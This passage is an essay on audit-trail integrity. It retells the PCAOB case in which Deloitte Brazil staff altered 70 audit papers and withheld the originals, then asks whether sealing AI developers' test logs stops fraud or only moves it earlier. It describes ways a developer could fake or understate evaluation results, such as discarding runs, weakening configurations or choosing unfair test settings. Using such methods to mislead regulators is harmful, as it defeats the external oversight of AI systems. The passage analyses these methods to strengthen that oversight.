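Financial auditors have kept files for inspectors for much longer than AI developers have, and some have falsified them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States, describes one such case at Deloitte's Brazilian firm in its *Order Instituting Disciplinary Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing Sanctions* (2016).

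On 8 March 2012, the PCAOB told the firm that inspectors would arrive in 18 days to inspect its audit of the airline Gol's 2010 accounts. The partner in charge knew that the audit had broken the rules, and he told three colleagues to rewrite the file. Together they changed 56 papers from the yearly audit and 14 from quarterly reviews. For another client, some CDs of audit papers were missing, so a partner had a manager set back his computer's clock and burn new ones.

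The inspectors accepted the papers. After the PCAOB opened an inquiry in 2013, the firm handed over the altered versions again and withheld the originals. In September 2014, a senior partner signed a certificate stating that the firm had produced everything the investigators had asked for, though he knew it hadn't. As late as 2015, investigators were showing altered papers to witnesses without realising they were false.

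Three kinds of evidence exposed the fraud. In October 2015, investigators confronted the partner in charge with evidence that two presentations had changed. The firm then compared its original files with the versions it had given the inspectors and found all 70 altered papers. In early 2016, investigators noticed that some files for the other client had last-modified dates long after the audit. In January 2016, a manager who had helped alter the Gol papers told investigators that he had recorded his superiors on his phone. In one recording, a senior partner told him to remove evidence from his computer.

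The firm paid $8 million, and the PCAOB brought separate cases against at least eleven people. In March 2017, the PCAOB also announced orders against the firm's former chairman and former chief executive (PCAOB, 2017).

The fraud lasted more than three years although many people knew about it, so the need for accomplices does not reliably prevent fraud. The files could be compared only because the firm still had the originals. An AI developer that edited a log and deleted the original would remove that evidence.

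When the firm denied having one of the presentations, investigators could produce the copy that PCAOB inspectors had kept since 2012. That copy showed the denial was false, but it was itself an altered version. A third party's copy preserves the original only if the third party receives it before anyone has a reason to change it.

### Whether sealing stops fraud or moves it

If the firm had sealed the Gol file when closing it, inspectors would have found the alterations as soon as they compared the hashes. The forgers altered several papers to suggest that the audit team had relied on a particular accounting rule in 2010. Nobody at the firm had thought of that rule until months after the audit, so they couldn't have included it in a file sealed on time. Someone who has to falsify a record immediately must guess what investigators will ask about years later and make every invented detail agree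 with all the other sealed files.

The opposing view is that a seal only means that any fraud happens before the developer makes the record. This objection is strong for a test with a fixed pass limit, because the developer already knows on the day of the test that two successes are too many. It can invent the result, weaken the configuration or discard the run, and then seal the resulting record.

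Sealing a record protects it most when the motive to falsify it appears later, as with the transcripts behind an incident that nobody has noticed yet. It protects the headline score of a release test much less. For that score, a regulator would gain more from a run number issued before the model loads than from a stronger seal on the finished log. Attested hardware can make it much harder to invent results or edit them before they are sealed, and penalties for false signatures give staff a reason to refuse to sign false records.

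A developer can still openly choose test settings that understate what the model can do. For example, a sealed log may accurately state that the model had ten minutes and one attempt per task. An expert has to read the settings and decide whether they gave the model a fair chance.
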